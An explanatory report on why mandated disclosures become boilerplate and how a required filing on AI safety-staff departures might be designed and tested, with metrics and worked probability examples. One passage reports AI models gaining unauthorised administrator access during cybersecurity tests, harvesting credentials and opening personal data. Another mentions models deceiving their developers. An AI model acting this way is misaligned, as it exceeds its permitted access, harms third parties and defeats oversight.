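# Why mandated disclosures become boilerplate, and how a required statement on AI safety departures would fare

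## Mandated disclosure, boilerplate and the idea of an exit filing

Mandated disclosure is information that a law or regulator requires someone to state, usually in writing. Lenders must state the cost of a loan, doctors must describe the risks of an operation, and companies that sell shares to the public must describe their business, their accounts and the risks they face. Lawmakers like the method because it gives people the facts and leaves them free to decide for themselves. But the people who write the statements often settle on stock phrases that satisfy the rule without informing anyone.

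That weakness matters for a possible law that would require AI developers to file a statement whenever a member of their safety staff leaves, covering the reasons or circumstances. Such a statement would be an exit filing. Safety staff are people whose main work is to assess or reduce the risks of the developer's models. No such requirement appears to be in force, so evidence on how it would fare has to come from similar, older disclosure rules, above all the American rules for listed companies.

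### The American filings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets disclosure rules for listed companies. Most of them must file an annual report, Form 10-K, which covers set topics in a fixed order. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the SEC's guide for investors, explains that the commission decides what the report must cover and the company writes the text. The chief executive and the chief financial officer certify that the report is accurate, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements. SEC staff review the reports and may send a comment letter asking a company to explain or improve a passage, but the commission does not vouch for the text. The report's risk factors section lists the most significant risks to the company or its securities.

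A company must file Form 8-K soon after certain events, in most cases within four business days, so that investors need not wait for the next periodic report. Two of the form's items come close to an exit filing. According to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, a company that changes its auditor must report certain disagreements with the departing firm over the previous two fiscal years. It must also report some warnings that led to no disagreement, such as a warning that the auditor could no longer rely on what management told it. When a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the circumstances and file any letter the director has written about the resignation. For a departing chief financial officer, the guide mentions only a duty to disclose the departure. An exit filing would therefore require a company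 to disclose more about a departing safety researcher than this rule requires about most of its top executives.

### Boilerplate, stickiness and specificity

Boilerplate is wording so common across filers that a reader learns little about any one of them. If nine AI developers each report that an employee "has decided to pursue other opportunities", all nine statements may be true, but a reader cannot learn from them how the departures differed.

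Stickiness is the share of a filing's text carried over from the same filer's previous filing. If a developer's September filing has ten sentences of equal length and eight come from its previous filing in March, the September filing's stickiness is 80%.

Specificity is the number of names, places, dates and amounts in a text, relative to its length. "A researcher left after a change in testing" has none. "Maria Lenz left the Dublin office on 3 March, after the company cut testing from six weeks to nine days" has five in twenty words. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) bases its measure on this idea. A company tells investors more by naming Microsoft as the supplier its China business depends on than by mentioning "one supplier" in "one of our geographic segments".

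A computer can measure boilerplate, stickiness and specificity (the formulas come later). Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, did this for the annual reports of 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. In the median report, 29% of the words were in sentences containing phrases very common among other companies (boilerplate), and 67% were in sentences containing phrases from the same company's report of the year before (stickiness). Boilerplate and stickiness rose over the period, while specificity fell. They note that they did not directly measure how useful the content was.

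Complaints about "boilerplate" tend to conflate three failures. Filers may copy one another, repeat their own text from one filing to the next, or write something new and specific that still conceals the reason.

Comparing filings side by side reveals copying between filers. Unchanged text can be appropriate, depending on the subject. A company with a factory on an earthquake fault faces the same risk every year and can reasonably describe it in the same words. An exit filing covers a new event and usually a different person, so repeated text should raise more suspicion, although the same sentence could truthfully describe two researchers who resigned over the same dispute.

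Concealment is the hardest of the three to detect. An invented filing might read: "Maria Lenz, who joined the Dublin office in June 2023, left on 3 March; Tomas Reyes will lead her team of eleven from 10 March." This would do well on every measure above, because no other developer would file the same sentence, none of it comes from an earlier filing, and it is full of names and dates. But it leaves out why she left, and software that compares texts will not detect the omission, because only someone who already knows the reason can tell what is missing.

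### The case against mandated disclosure

Some legal scholars think the problem goes beyond wording. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a working paper that the University of Pennsylvania Law Review published the following year, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is inherent in the method. They examined rules that require one party to give another a standard set of information to help with a decision, and found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They then surveyed the empirical studies and concluded that people mostly do not use the information they receive.

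They argue that lawmakers, disclosers and readers must each get a series of things right, and that a failure at any point is enough to defeat the purpose of disclosure.

Lawmakers must first identify a real problem that information could solve, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider think they seldom check whether they have one. A scandal creates pressure to act, and a disclosure rule looks cheap, easy and hard to oppose; the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 passed the US Senate by 92 votes to none. Lawmakers must then decide how much disclosure to require. Mandates tend to grow and rarely shrink, because someone can always imagine a reader who would benefit from one more fact. Finally, lawmakers must word the requirement. A vague standard leaves disclosers guessing, and nervous ones disclose far too much to protect themselves, while a precise list works only if its drafters foresaw what would matter.

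Disclosers have to interpret the rule, gather the information and present it clearly. They also have to be willing to do so, yet lawmakers usually impose a mandate because they suspect that disclosers are holding something back. Disclosers who choose their own words can usually make the facts look better. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen treatment. More often, they presented the incentives as a reward for good care. A discloser can also follow the letter of a rule mechanically, as one hospital unit did by using a single consent statement for all its varied procedures.

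Lastly, readers must find the information, understand it, remember it and use it well. In studies of medical consent, patients correctly recalled about a third of the basic information when asked open-ended questions. Even a capable and willing reader faces what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. Lawmakers consider each disclosure on its own, but it competes with every other disclosure and with everything else the reader has to do.

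They argue that mandated disclosure can do harm as well as waste effort. Mandated text can crowd out more useful information. It can also protect businesses, since one that has handed over the correct form can more easily defend an oppressive contract term against the charge that it was hidden. Ben-Shahar (2014) took a harder line in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the book that grew out of the article, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

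### Replies, and how far they reach

Critics have answered that the evidence is too narrow to support so broad a conclusion, because most of it concerns notices to consumers, borrowers and patients. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, made this point in *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review. He accepted much of the criticism of medical consent forms and loan papers, but thought securities disclosure might fare better under close examination, because accountants certify the figures and both private litigants and the government can pursue lies. He also objected that the book groups mandated disclosures with the terms and conditions that companies write to protect themselves, which no disclosure law requires.

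Ben-Shahar and Schneider narrowed the claim in their reply, *Response to Disclosurites*, in The Regulatory Review. They limited it to rules that require one party to a transaction to inform the other, which excludes reports to government, such as emissions data for an environmental agency, that officials need in order to regulate. They still listed investor protection among the areas of chronic failure.

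For company filings, the main reply is that the intended readers are professionals. *The Essential Role of Securities Regulation* (Goshen and Parchomovsky, 2006) argues that securities law exists to create a competitive market for professional investors and analysts. On that view, it hardly matters whether ordinary shareholders read annual reports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubted that expert readers protect anyone else, partly because a business can give the few who read the fine print a better deal than the rest, and partly because experts can get the information without a mandate. Neither reason applies well to company filings, because professional trading moves the share price that everybody pays, and analysts have no independent way to learn what an auditor told the board in private.

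Some evidence suggests that professionals do respond to what companies write. Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more in the three days around the filing of an annual report when its risk factors were more specific. They also found that the gap between Morgan Stanley analysts' optimistic and pessimistic valuations of a company reliably predicted how far its share price would later stray from their central estimate, but only for companies with more specific risk factors. These are correlations, and the price reaction appeared only among companies that had little to lose by informing competitors, which makes the finding harder to apply to AI developers. Companies with more to protect also wrote less specifically.

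Professionals also miss information in filings. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) describes work by economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago, who found that changes in the text of annual reports had little immediate effect on share prices but strongly predicted later movements. Investors were slow to use information that was already available. The finding complicates the case against sticky text, because a change of wording is easiest to notice when the rest has stayed the same.

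Another reply is that disclosure can work even if nobody reads it. Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker interviewed 20 American mutual fund professionals in 2023 and 2024, and reported in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* that the duty to write a prospectus disciplines the fund from within. Lawyers can tell a portfolio manager who strays from the stated strategy to return to it, and the yearly revision makes staff compare the text with what the fund is doing. Most of the interviewees produce or oversee disclosures for a living, so they may view the work favorably. Lytton and Tucker also say the effect depends on credible enforcement by the SEC and the threat of shareholder lawsuits.

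The replies are strongest against the last part of the chain, because an exit filing would have few readers and many of them would be experts with time to study it. They are much weaker against the middle part, where a discloser with something to hide picks the words. A developer whose safety lead resigned in protest has at least as strong a motive to soften the account as a health plan has when describing its doctors' pay.

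### What an exit filing would contain, and why a regulator might want one

The developer would file the statement, because it is the party a regulator can most easily reach and penalise. The departing person could add a letter saying whether they agree with the company's account. The duty would cover safety staff, including those well below director or senior executive. As with Form 8-K, the departure itself would trigger the filing, which would be due within days rather than included in the next annual report. The developer would have to state the reasons for the departure or the circumstances around it, and in particular whether the person had been in dispute with the company about risk.

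The filing might be made public or given to a regulator in confidence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider exclude reports to government from their thesis, so it would not cover a confidential filing. Their points about disclosers would still apply, because the company would have much the same reasons to be vague.

Safety staff may know about test results, shortened evaluations and overruled objections long before a regulator does, and a resignation is one of the few signs visible from outside that something may have gone wrong. It is a poor sign by itself, because people also leave for more money, for a different city or from exhaustion. A count of departures would show that a team was shrinking, but the reasons stated in an exit filing could separate a dispute over a model's release from an ordinary change of job, and would show the regulator what to ask about next. The filing would also record the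 company's explanation at the time. If documents later contradicted it, the regulator could pursue the company for a false statement, provided the law penalises one.

The filing might also have an effect inside the company, of the sort Lytton and Tucker describe. Someone would have to find out why the person left, write it down and get a senior colleague to sign it. A developer that dislikes what it is about to file may try to settle the dispute earlier, or may pay the employee to agree to a blander statement.

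The duty could also penalise the wrong companies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe this problem with the Clery Act, which makes about 6,600 American colleges publish their crime figures. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report offences uncovers more crime, so it looks more dangerous. Similarly, a developer with two hundred safety staff will lose more of them in a year than a developer with ten. Unless each filing also gives the size of the team, the company that invested most in safety could look the most troubled.

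## Establishing what is already disclosed when AI safety staff leave

Outsiders usually learn why someone left an AI developer's safety staff only if that person decides to tell them. A required statement on such departures would be worth having only if it gave a regulator information missing from these voluntary accounts, the company's own filings and the reports that AI laws already require.

### What departing staff say

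The most prominent recent statement came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would act as responsibly. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

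Coxon narrowed the charge in an interview the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead the company to cut corners later, or to skip steps in overseeing its models. The truthful answer to a form question about whether he had objected to a particular safety decision might have been no, even though he left over safety concerns.

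A duty limited to safety staff would not have covered him anyway, because his main job was not to assess or reduce a model's risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes him as a pretraining researcher, meaning he worked on the first and largest stage of building a model.

Two colleagues who do work on safety then added details. Both were staying, so an exit filing would not have included their statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI models, wrote in a personal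 capacity that concern was greater among more senior employees. He added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

The company's response was much more general. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying that Anthropic had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, and called for a lawful way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models. None of this addressed why Coxon had left, and the same words would have suited almost any resignation over safety. A press office has no duty to explain a resignation, so a legal requirement might draw out more. Still, the response gives some idea of what a company would write if the rule let it choose the subject.

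Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is closer to the kind of case an exit filing would be meant for. Leike co-led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. He first announced only, "I resigned". Two days later he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A regulator could have checked the complaint about computing power against the company's records.

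Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-lead, left the same week. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and mentioned no dispute. Anyone who read only his statement would have had no reason to ask about computing power.

Other explanations have been vaguer or less direct. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public resignation letter in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees faced constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma was safety staff and chose his own words, so a rule that only let departing employees speak for themselves would not guarantee a useful answer. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, gave a clearer reason when he left OpenAI, but he gave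 it internally. According to American Bazaar, he reportedly wrote in a message to colleagues that the company had grown more hesitant to publish research critical of AI.

Some people leave without public explanation, and they are hard to count because no one has to record their departures. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term AI safety at the company had left. He could not give the reasons for every departure. OpenAI had no duty to confirm his figure or explain the departures.

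### What OpenAI's exit agreements restricted

Some former employees may have kept quiet because of a contract. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose company equity they had already earned, which for some people was worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

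OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where that promise bound both sides. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. Anthropic had put similar promises in some of its severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them.

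That same month the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, and it applies to private as well as listed companies. The rule protects reports to the SEC, but not public explanations of why someone resigned.

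Because of the old agreements, silence from someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that the person had no concerns. Later silence is only a little easier to interpret, because former staff must still protect trade secrets and can still accept money in return for a promise to say nothing. Equity can also discourage criticism, even when no contract clause forbids it. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic because he left two months before any of his equity there vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. A colleague with vested shares in a company about to go public would have had more to lose by speaking.

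### What securities law requires

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published by the end of that month, called it a $1 trillion public company. Anthropic now has to file Form 8-K when certain people leave. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors and certain officers: the president, the principal executive, financial, accounting and operating officers, anyone who does a similar job, and the "named executive officers". These are the executives whose pay the company must publish, usually the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three best-paid others.

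When one of these officers leaves, the company must report the date but not the reason. The duty to describe the circumstances applies only to directors, and it covers removals for cause as well as resignations over a disagreement.

A researcher like Coxon falls far outside the list, and a team leader like Hubinger almost certainly does too. A chief safety officer might be on it, if the job came with enough authority and pay, but the company would have to report only the departure and its date. OpenAI does not have to report even that while it remains private.

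Item 5.02 would cover slightly more at Anthropic because of the company's unusual structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally have the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their expertise is meant to include AI safety. If a director elected by the trust resigned over a dispute about safety, the company would have to describe the dispute. The rule would not apply to a trustee who resigned for the same reason, because trustees are not directors.

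Since 2020 an SEC rule has required companies to describe their "human capital resources" in the annual report where this is material to understanding the business, including the number of employees and any measures that management focuses on, such as those for keeping staff. A company that tracked turnover in its safety team would report it here if it thought the figure important to investors, and could leave it out if it considered the figure immaterial. The rule does not require companies to explain why any individual left.

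Companies must also avoid misleading investors. If an AI developer announced that its safety team was stable while half the team was resigning, investors could sue over the half-truth. They would have a much weaker case if the developer had said nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a "pure omission" cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. The test is stricter for a prospectus, since investors can also sue if it omits a fact that the rules require. But no rule specifically requires a prospectus to state that safety researchers have left.

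### What the Anthropic and SpaceX prospectuses say

A company normally files a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus, before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, seven weeks after Coxon's posts. The risk factors take up about a third of the document. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

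Parts of them are specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than it could develop and test safety measures for them, which is close to what Coxon said he feared.

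The prospectus is less specific about dissent among the staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization". That phrase accurately covers Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, but an investor can't learn from it how many employees are worried, how senior they are or whether any resigned. Hubinger's short post on X was more informative because it gave a probability, a time limit and a verdict on the company's plans. Mills' account of the filing's most extreme warnings does not mention resignations.

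Readers disagreed about how frank the document was. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read it closely and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that existential risk appears only briefly, and only in the passive voice. He also called such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thought some parts still deserve attention. The passive voice matters for departures because a company can truthfully write that concerns exist without mentioning who holds them or who acted on them.

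An investor group complained more directly about SpaceX's prospectus, objecting that it left out departures at xAI, the developer of the Grok models. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February 2026, and half of xAI's twelve founders had left by the middle of that month. Founders are not necessarily safety staff, but the objection shows that at least some investors want to know who has left an AI developer. Because no item of Form S-1 requires a list of departures, these investors have to argue that the missing facts were material or that leaving them out made something else misleading. They would not need that argument if companies had a specific duty to report departures.

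### What AI laws and codes require

The main AI laws and codes in California, New York and the European Union do not require a developer to report that a member of its safety staff has left, or why. They focus mainly on models, incidents and the company's procedures for managing risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm. They also agree to assign responsibility for managing risk within the company and to give the people responsible enough resources. A mass resignation might make that last commitment hard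 to keep, but the code does not require signatories to report the resignation itself.

No US federal statute creates such a duty either. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees from retaliation for reporting AI dangers, but it would not require employers to explain departures. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Huamani reported. That bill would go much further than a disclosure rule. The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments, so it imposes no legal duty.

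California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring disclosure when AI safety staff leave. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. They do not include resignations, even those prompted by a critical safety incident.

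SB 53 also protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They are nearly the same group as the safety staff an exit filing would cover. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and it may not retaliate if they do. Large developers must also give them an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of their reports.

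These protections help an employee who is willing to make a report, but they do not cover posts on X, where Coxon and Leike explained their departures. If a covered employee resigns over a dispute without reporting it, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the state about the dispute or the resignation.

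## Setting a test for whether the filings are informative

If a legislature does require developers to explain these departures, the regulator should decide before the rule takes effect what would show that the explanations are not worth having. Once filings exist, the companies that write them and the officials who asked for them will have reasons to call them adequate, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider observed that disclosure rules rarely shrink.

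The test has to check whether the filings are true as well as how they are worded, because software can easily detect stock wording but cannot detect that a filer has concealed its reason for a departure.

### Measuring the wording

Dyer and colleagues calculate boilerplate and stickiness sentence by sentence. They treat a four-word phrase as common if at least 75% of companies use it in the same year, and they count every word of any sentence that contains one:

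Boilerplate = words in sentences containing a common four-word phrase ÷ all words

For stickiness, the phrase must be eight words long and must match one in the same company's report of the year before:

Stickiness = words in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the previous report ÷ all words

Hope and colleagues measure specificity with a program that recognises seven kinds of item: names of people, places and organisations, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times.

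Specificity = number of such items ÷ all words

Dyer and colleagues multiply this last figure by 1,000 to make it easier to read. The median annual report in their sample scored about 51.

To see how the formulas behave on an exit filing, suppose that twenty developers file in a given year and that at least fifteen of them use the phrases "has left the company" and "and wish them well". One of the twenty has another departure to report. Here are three filings it might make, all invented:

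- "A member of our safety staff has left the company to pursue other opportunities. We thank them for their contribution and wish them well."
- "Ines Moreau left our Toronto office on 12 May. Her team of nine now reports to Daniel Osei."
- "A member of our safety staff has left the company. They objected to our releasing a model before we had finished testing it."

The "other opportunities" text is identical to the developer's previous filing, which was about someone else. The text therefore scores 100% for both boilerplate and stickiness, and it contains no names or dates.

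The Moreau filing shares no phrase with any other filing. Its 18 words contain four items (two people, a city and a date), or 222 items per 1,000 words (4 ÷ 18 × 1,000). The "nine" does not count because a bare number is not one of the seven kinds of item.

The filing about the objection has 23 words. Its opening sentence contains "has left the company", so all ten words of that sentence count as boilerplate, or 43% of the filing. The same sentence begins with eight words from the previous filing, so stickiness is also 43%.

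| Invented filing | Words | Boilerplate | Stickiness | Specificity per 1,000 words | Reports the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Other opportunities" | 24 | 100% | 100% | 0 | No |
| Moreau | 18 | 0% | 0% | 222 | No |
| Objection to a release | 23 | 43% | 43% | 0 | Yes |

The Moreau filing scores best in every column but omits why she left. The only text a regulator could act on scores much worse. If the developer had joined that text's two sentences into one ("has left the company after objecting to..."), every word would have counted as both boilerplate and sticky, and the filing would have scored the same as the empty one.

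Some of this trouble comes from the filings being so short. Dyer and colleagues dropped any report under 3,000 words, but an exit filing may have only twenty. In a filing that short, a single name adds 50 to the specificity score, which is about the median annual report's total. Scoring a year's filings as one text would make the figures steadier. The regulator should also remove any sentences that its own form supplies, or they will be counted as boilerplate. And if only four developers file, a phrase will count as "common" when just three of them use it.

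No single measure of a filing's text can stand in for the others. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), whose boilerplate measure Dyer and colleagues adapted, scored 87,608 annual reports from companies outside the United States on length, readability, boilerplate and similarity to other companies' reports. Most of the correlations among these scores were below about 0.3.

Shared wording is not always a fault, either. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, a 2019 article on twenty years of American share offerings, found that more boilerplate was associated with some gains in efficiency. A bad text score is a good reason for an official to read the filings, but it does not prove that they have failed.

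Hope and colleagues checked their measure against human judgement by asking accounting students to rate a sample of risk sections for specificity. The ratings correlated with the program's scores at 0.51, so the count captures part of what readers mean by "specific" but misses a good deal. Hope and colleagues also assume that companies can withhold details but cannot mislead, which may be fair for a list of business risks but is much harder to accept when a company describes a dispute with someone who has just left.

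### What a reader should believe afterwards

A filing is informative only if it changes what a reader should believe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that 30% of the safety staff who leave have safety reasons for going. For some of them the filing states that reason. Every other filing, whether or not it hides something, gives "personal reasons". Call the share of safety-motivated departures whose filings state the safety reason the disclosure rate, *d*. Then:

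Probability of a safety reason, given "personal reasons" = 0.3 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.3 × (1 − *d*) + 0.7]

The numerator is the share of leavers whose safety reasons stay hidden, and the denominator is that share plus the 70% who had no such reasons.

Suppose 100 employees leave, 30 of them for safety reasons. If one in ten of those 30 discloses the reason, three filings mention safety. The other 27 give "personal reasons", as do the 70 people who left for ordinary reasons. A reader who sees one of these 97 filings should put the chance of a hidden safety reason at 27 in 97, or about 28%, compared with 30% before reading it.

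If the disclosure rate is eight in ten, 24 filings state the safety reason and six give "personal reasons" instead. That phrase now appears in 76 filings, and the probability that it conceals a safety reason falls to 6 in 76, or about 8%. A reader can therefore treat it as useful evidence that safety was not the reason.

The contrast holds under other starting assumptions. If only 10% of people who leave have safety reasons, a filing of "personal reasons" lowers the probability that a person had them to 9% at the poor disclosure rate and to 2% at the good one. If half have safety reasons, the probability falls to 47% and 17%.

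The filings for ordinary departures matter too. Suppose the disclosure rate is still only one in ten, but the developer gives a concrete and harmless reason, such as a move to Lisbon or a better-paid job, for half of the 70 ordinary departures. "Personal reasons" then covers 35 ordinary departures and the 27 hidden safety departures, so the probability of a safety reason behind the phrase is 27 in 62, or 44%, high enough to make it a warning sign. A regulator can therefore gain from requiring detail in ordinary cases, even if companies with something to hide stay vague. The gain will last only until those companies start to supply harmless details too.

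The disclosure rate is therefore the figure to watch. Nobody can calculate it from the filings alone, because that requires counting the departures disguised in them.

### Checking the filings against outside evidence

One way to estimate the disclosure rate is to compare filings with what emerges later, such as through a lawsuit, a whistleblower's report or a former employee's own account. If OpenAI had been required to file when Jan Leike resigned, and had given "personal reasons", his posts about computing power would have contradicted the filing within days. This method takes little effort, but it catches only the cases that come to light. Anyone who stays silent because of a contract, unsold shares or a dislike of publicity looks the same as someone who agrees with the filing. Later events can therefore establish a minimum number of misleading filings, but not that the rest were honest.

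Confidential interviews reach some of the people who stay silent. The best model is an old study of a university, Campion's *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (1991), which covered regular employees who left during 1987. The university would not release an employee's final pay cheque until a supervisor had completed an official form, choosing one reason for the departure from a list. Three to fifteen months after the employees left, Campion wrote to them at home and asked in open questions why they had gone. He told them to ignore whatever they had said to their supervisor and promised that nobody else would see their individual answers.

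The official forms almost never recorded dissatisfaction with supervision as a reason for leaving. It made up 0.4% of the reasons in the files (one file) but 9.5% of those the leavers gave (about 44 mentions). "Personal factors" made up 11.3% of the reasons in the files and 3.0% of those the leavers gave.

As a disclosure rate, one in 44 is far lower than the pessimistic figure in the Bayes example. The comparison is slightly unfair because the forms had room for only one reason, while the leavers gave 1.67 on average, and some people who disliked their supervisor probably had a bigger reason for going. Campion also noticed that the form required an explanation for certain reasons, including dislike of the supervisor, and that supervisors seemed to avoid those boxes.

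Campion also sent a questionnaire to the supervisors and told them not to feel bound by the official form. They still hardly ever mentioned supervision (0.3% of their reasons), so asking the developer again in private is unlikely to help, and the check has to go to the person who left. The files matched the leavers' accounts on at least one reason in 71% of cases, but missed nearly every complaint about the boss. A regulator who measured overall agreement would have passed that system, so regulators should ask specifically about departures with safety reasons.

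A developer's own exit interviews are a poor substitute. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* (König, Richter and Isak, 2021) reviews studies going back to the 1960s in which leavers held back their opinions or gave more acceptable reasons for leaving than they did in later questionnaires. People want to leave a good impression in case they meet their employer again. The paper also surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job, 67 of whom had an exit interview. The direct supervisor conducted about four in five of these interviews, and most took place on one of the last two working days. Safety researchers have only a few large developers to work for, so their motive to part on good terms is probably at least as strong.

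Even a well-run check will miss people. Campion got replies from 61.5% of the former employees for whom he had an address. Recent surveys by employers had similar response rates. *Healthcare workforce mobility and organisational turnover in Sweden, 2014–2024* reports an average of roughly 60% at a healthcare organisation with more than 50,000 employees, and in *Testing job wellbeing indicators among community behavioral health workers*, 35 of 61 leavers replied. Interviews with former AI staff could have a lower response rate, since some will fear for their equity or their next job.

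The missing answers can matter a lot. Suppose 50 people leave, 30 agree to an interview and nine of those give safety reasons. The obvious estimate is nine in 30, or 30%. But the true share is 18% if none of the other 20 had safety reasons, and 58% if all of them did. The regulator should publish that range along with the estimate.

### How many filings it takes

The first handful of filings can't reliably show whether the rule is working. Suppose that a quarter of leavers have safety reasons and that all of them would say so in their filings. Any one filing then has a 75% chance of containing no safety reason, and the chance that ten in a row contain none is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Ten such filings in a row would be suspicious, but this will sometimes happen even when the rule is working perfectly. For thirty filings, the chance falls to 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600.

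Thirty filings is only a rough threshold. If one leaver in ten has safety reasons and every filing is honest, ten filings in a row will cite no safety reasons 35% of the time, and thirty in a row will do so 4% of the time. So a long run of such filings could mean that companies are hiding safety reasons or that those reasons are rarer than the regulator supposed. The regulator can find out which through interviews, but not by collecting more filings.

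The calculation also assumes that departures are independent. If five researchers resign over the same dispute, the company will probably decide once how to describe it, so the five filings are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

A single developer will seldom have enough cases. If it has 30 safety staff and loses six a year, it will take five years to make 30 filings. The regulator will have to pool filings from several developers at first, and accept that a company that never discloses anything may go unnoticed in the pooled figure.

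The outside check needs still more departures, because it depends on finding people who had safety reasons and will talk about them. If 30% of leavers have such reasons and 60% of those agree to talk, the regulator would need about 56 departures to find ten such people (10 ÷ 0.3 ÷ 0.6).

Ten filings are enough to separate a good rule from a very bad one. Suppose the regulator declares failure when five or fewer of the ten include the safety reason. A rule with a true disclosure rate of eight in ten would fail about 3% of the time, while a rule with a rate of one in ten would almost certainly fail. The test is weak between those rates. A rule with a rate of five in ten would fail only 62% of the time. A regulator that wants to distinguish five in ten from eight in ten needs more cases or a longer wait.

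### A monitoring procedure

The numbers in this procedure follow from the illustrative inputs above, and a regulator should replace them once it has a baseline.

1. Baseline. Before the rule takes effect, an independent body interviews safety staff who left in the previous two years and estimates how many had safety reasons. The regulator must first define the term. A definition limited to disputes over particular decisions would leave out a reason like Jacob Coxon's.

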